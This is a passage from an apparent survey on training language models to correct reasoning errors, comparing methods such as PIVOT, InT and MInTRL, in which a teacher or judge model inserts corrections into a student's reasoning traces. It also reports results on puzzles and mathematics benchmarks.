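In *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a stronger teacher takes over after the student's first 512 tokens, regardless of where the error is, then writes a passage and hands control back. On three kinds of hard logic puzzle, this worked better than having the teacher start from the beginning. Replacing the student's opening with one by the teacher substantially lowered performance on Minesweeper. Help therefore seems to work best when it continues the student's own text, even if nobody has located an error. But the teacher could write up to 4,096 tokens, enough to find and fix mistakes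 along the way, whereas InT has only one short step.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues also show why it matters to train on the correction itself. On one of the puzzles, the student solved 0.14% of problems after training with the teacher's correct openings only as context, and 59.05% after also learning to write those openings. A correction can help the student finish a problem during training, but at test time the student has to produce that step unaided.

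### Corrections during reinforcement learning

InT collects its corrections once, before GRPO begins, so they address the original model's mistakes. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead inserts corrections while the model is generating its training traces. On mathematics, a judge reads each new chunk of 512 tokens. If it finds an error, it removes the text from the first wrong step onwards, writes a correction of up to 64 tokens and lets the model continue. The judge can correct half of the traces for each problem, and it stops making corrections after 200 of the 500 updates. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the judge's opinion.

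One experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model from the InT study, as both student and judge, and gave the judge a private plan of the solution. Average accuracy on three competitions was 47.26% with GRPO, and 52.29% and 48.47% with the two versions of MInTRL, which treat the inserted tokens differently in the loss. This supports the idea that a model can correct itself when it has access to a solution. However, the MInTRL paper cites InT without testing it, and no independent replication of InT seems to have appeared. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of locating the error from the effect of the information in the plan, because every judge had the plan.

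MInTRL worked best when the judge wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens, and it did worse than training without corrections when the judge inserted too many. A stronger judge from another model family didn't consistently improve the results, perhaps because its wording was less natural for the student. Corrections can also be wrong. In one trace, the student had already fixed a sign error, but the judge rejected the fix and put the wrong sign back, which led the student to a wrong answer. The outcome reward then counts against that trace, much as InT's filter removes corrections that never lead to a success.

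Other recent methods differ in who writes the correction. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marks every uncorrected error in a failed trace, not just the first, and writes a minimal replacement in the student's style. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) has the model write its own corrections, but first trains it on 45,000 examples to analyse and correct its errors. This training addresses a weakness that Yang and colleagues noticed in InT, where a model trained mainly for reasoning often failed to follow the instructions for writing an intervention.

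*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) keeps the wrong step in the input of its preference pairs. The chosen text is a correction, and the rejected text is the next wrong step. In the baker problem, the model would learn to follow "16 bags" with "wait, 90 divided by 5 is 18" rather than "16 bags at 4 dollars bring in 64 dollars". InT removes "16 bags" before training, so the model learns to avoid that mistake but gets no example of recovering from it.
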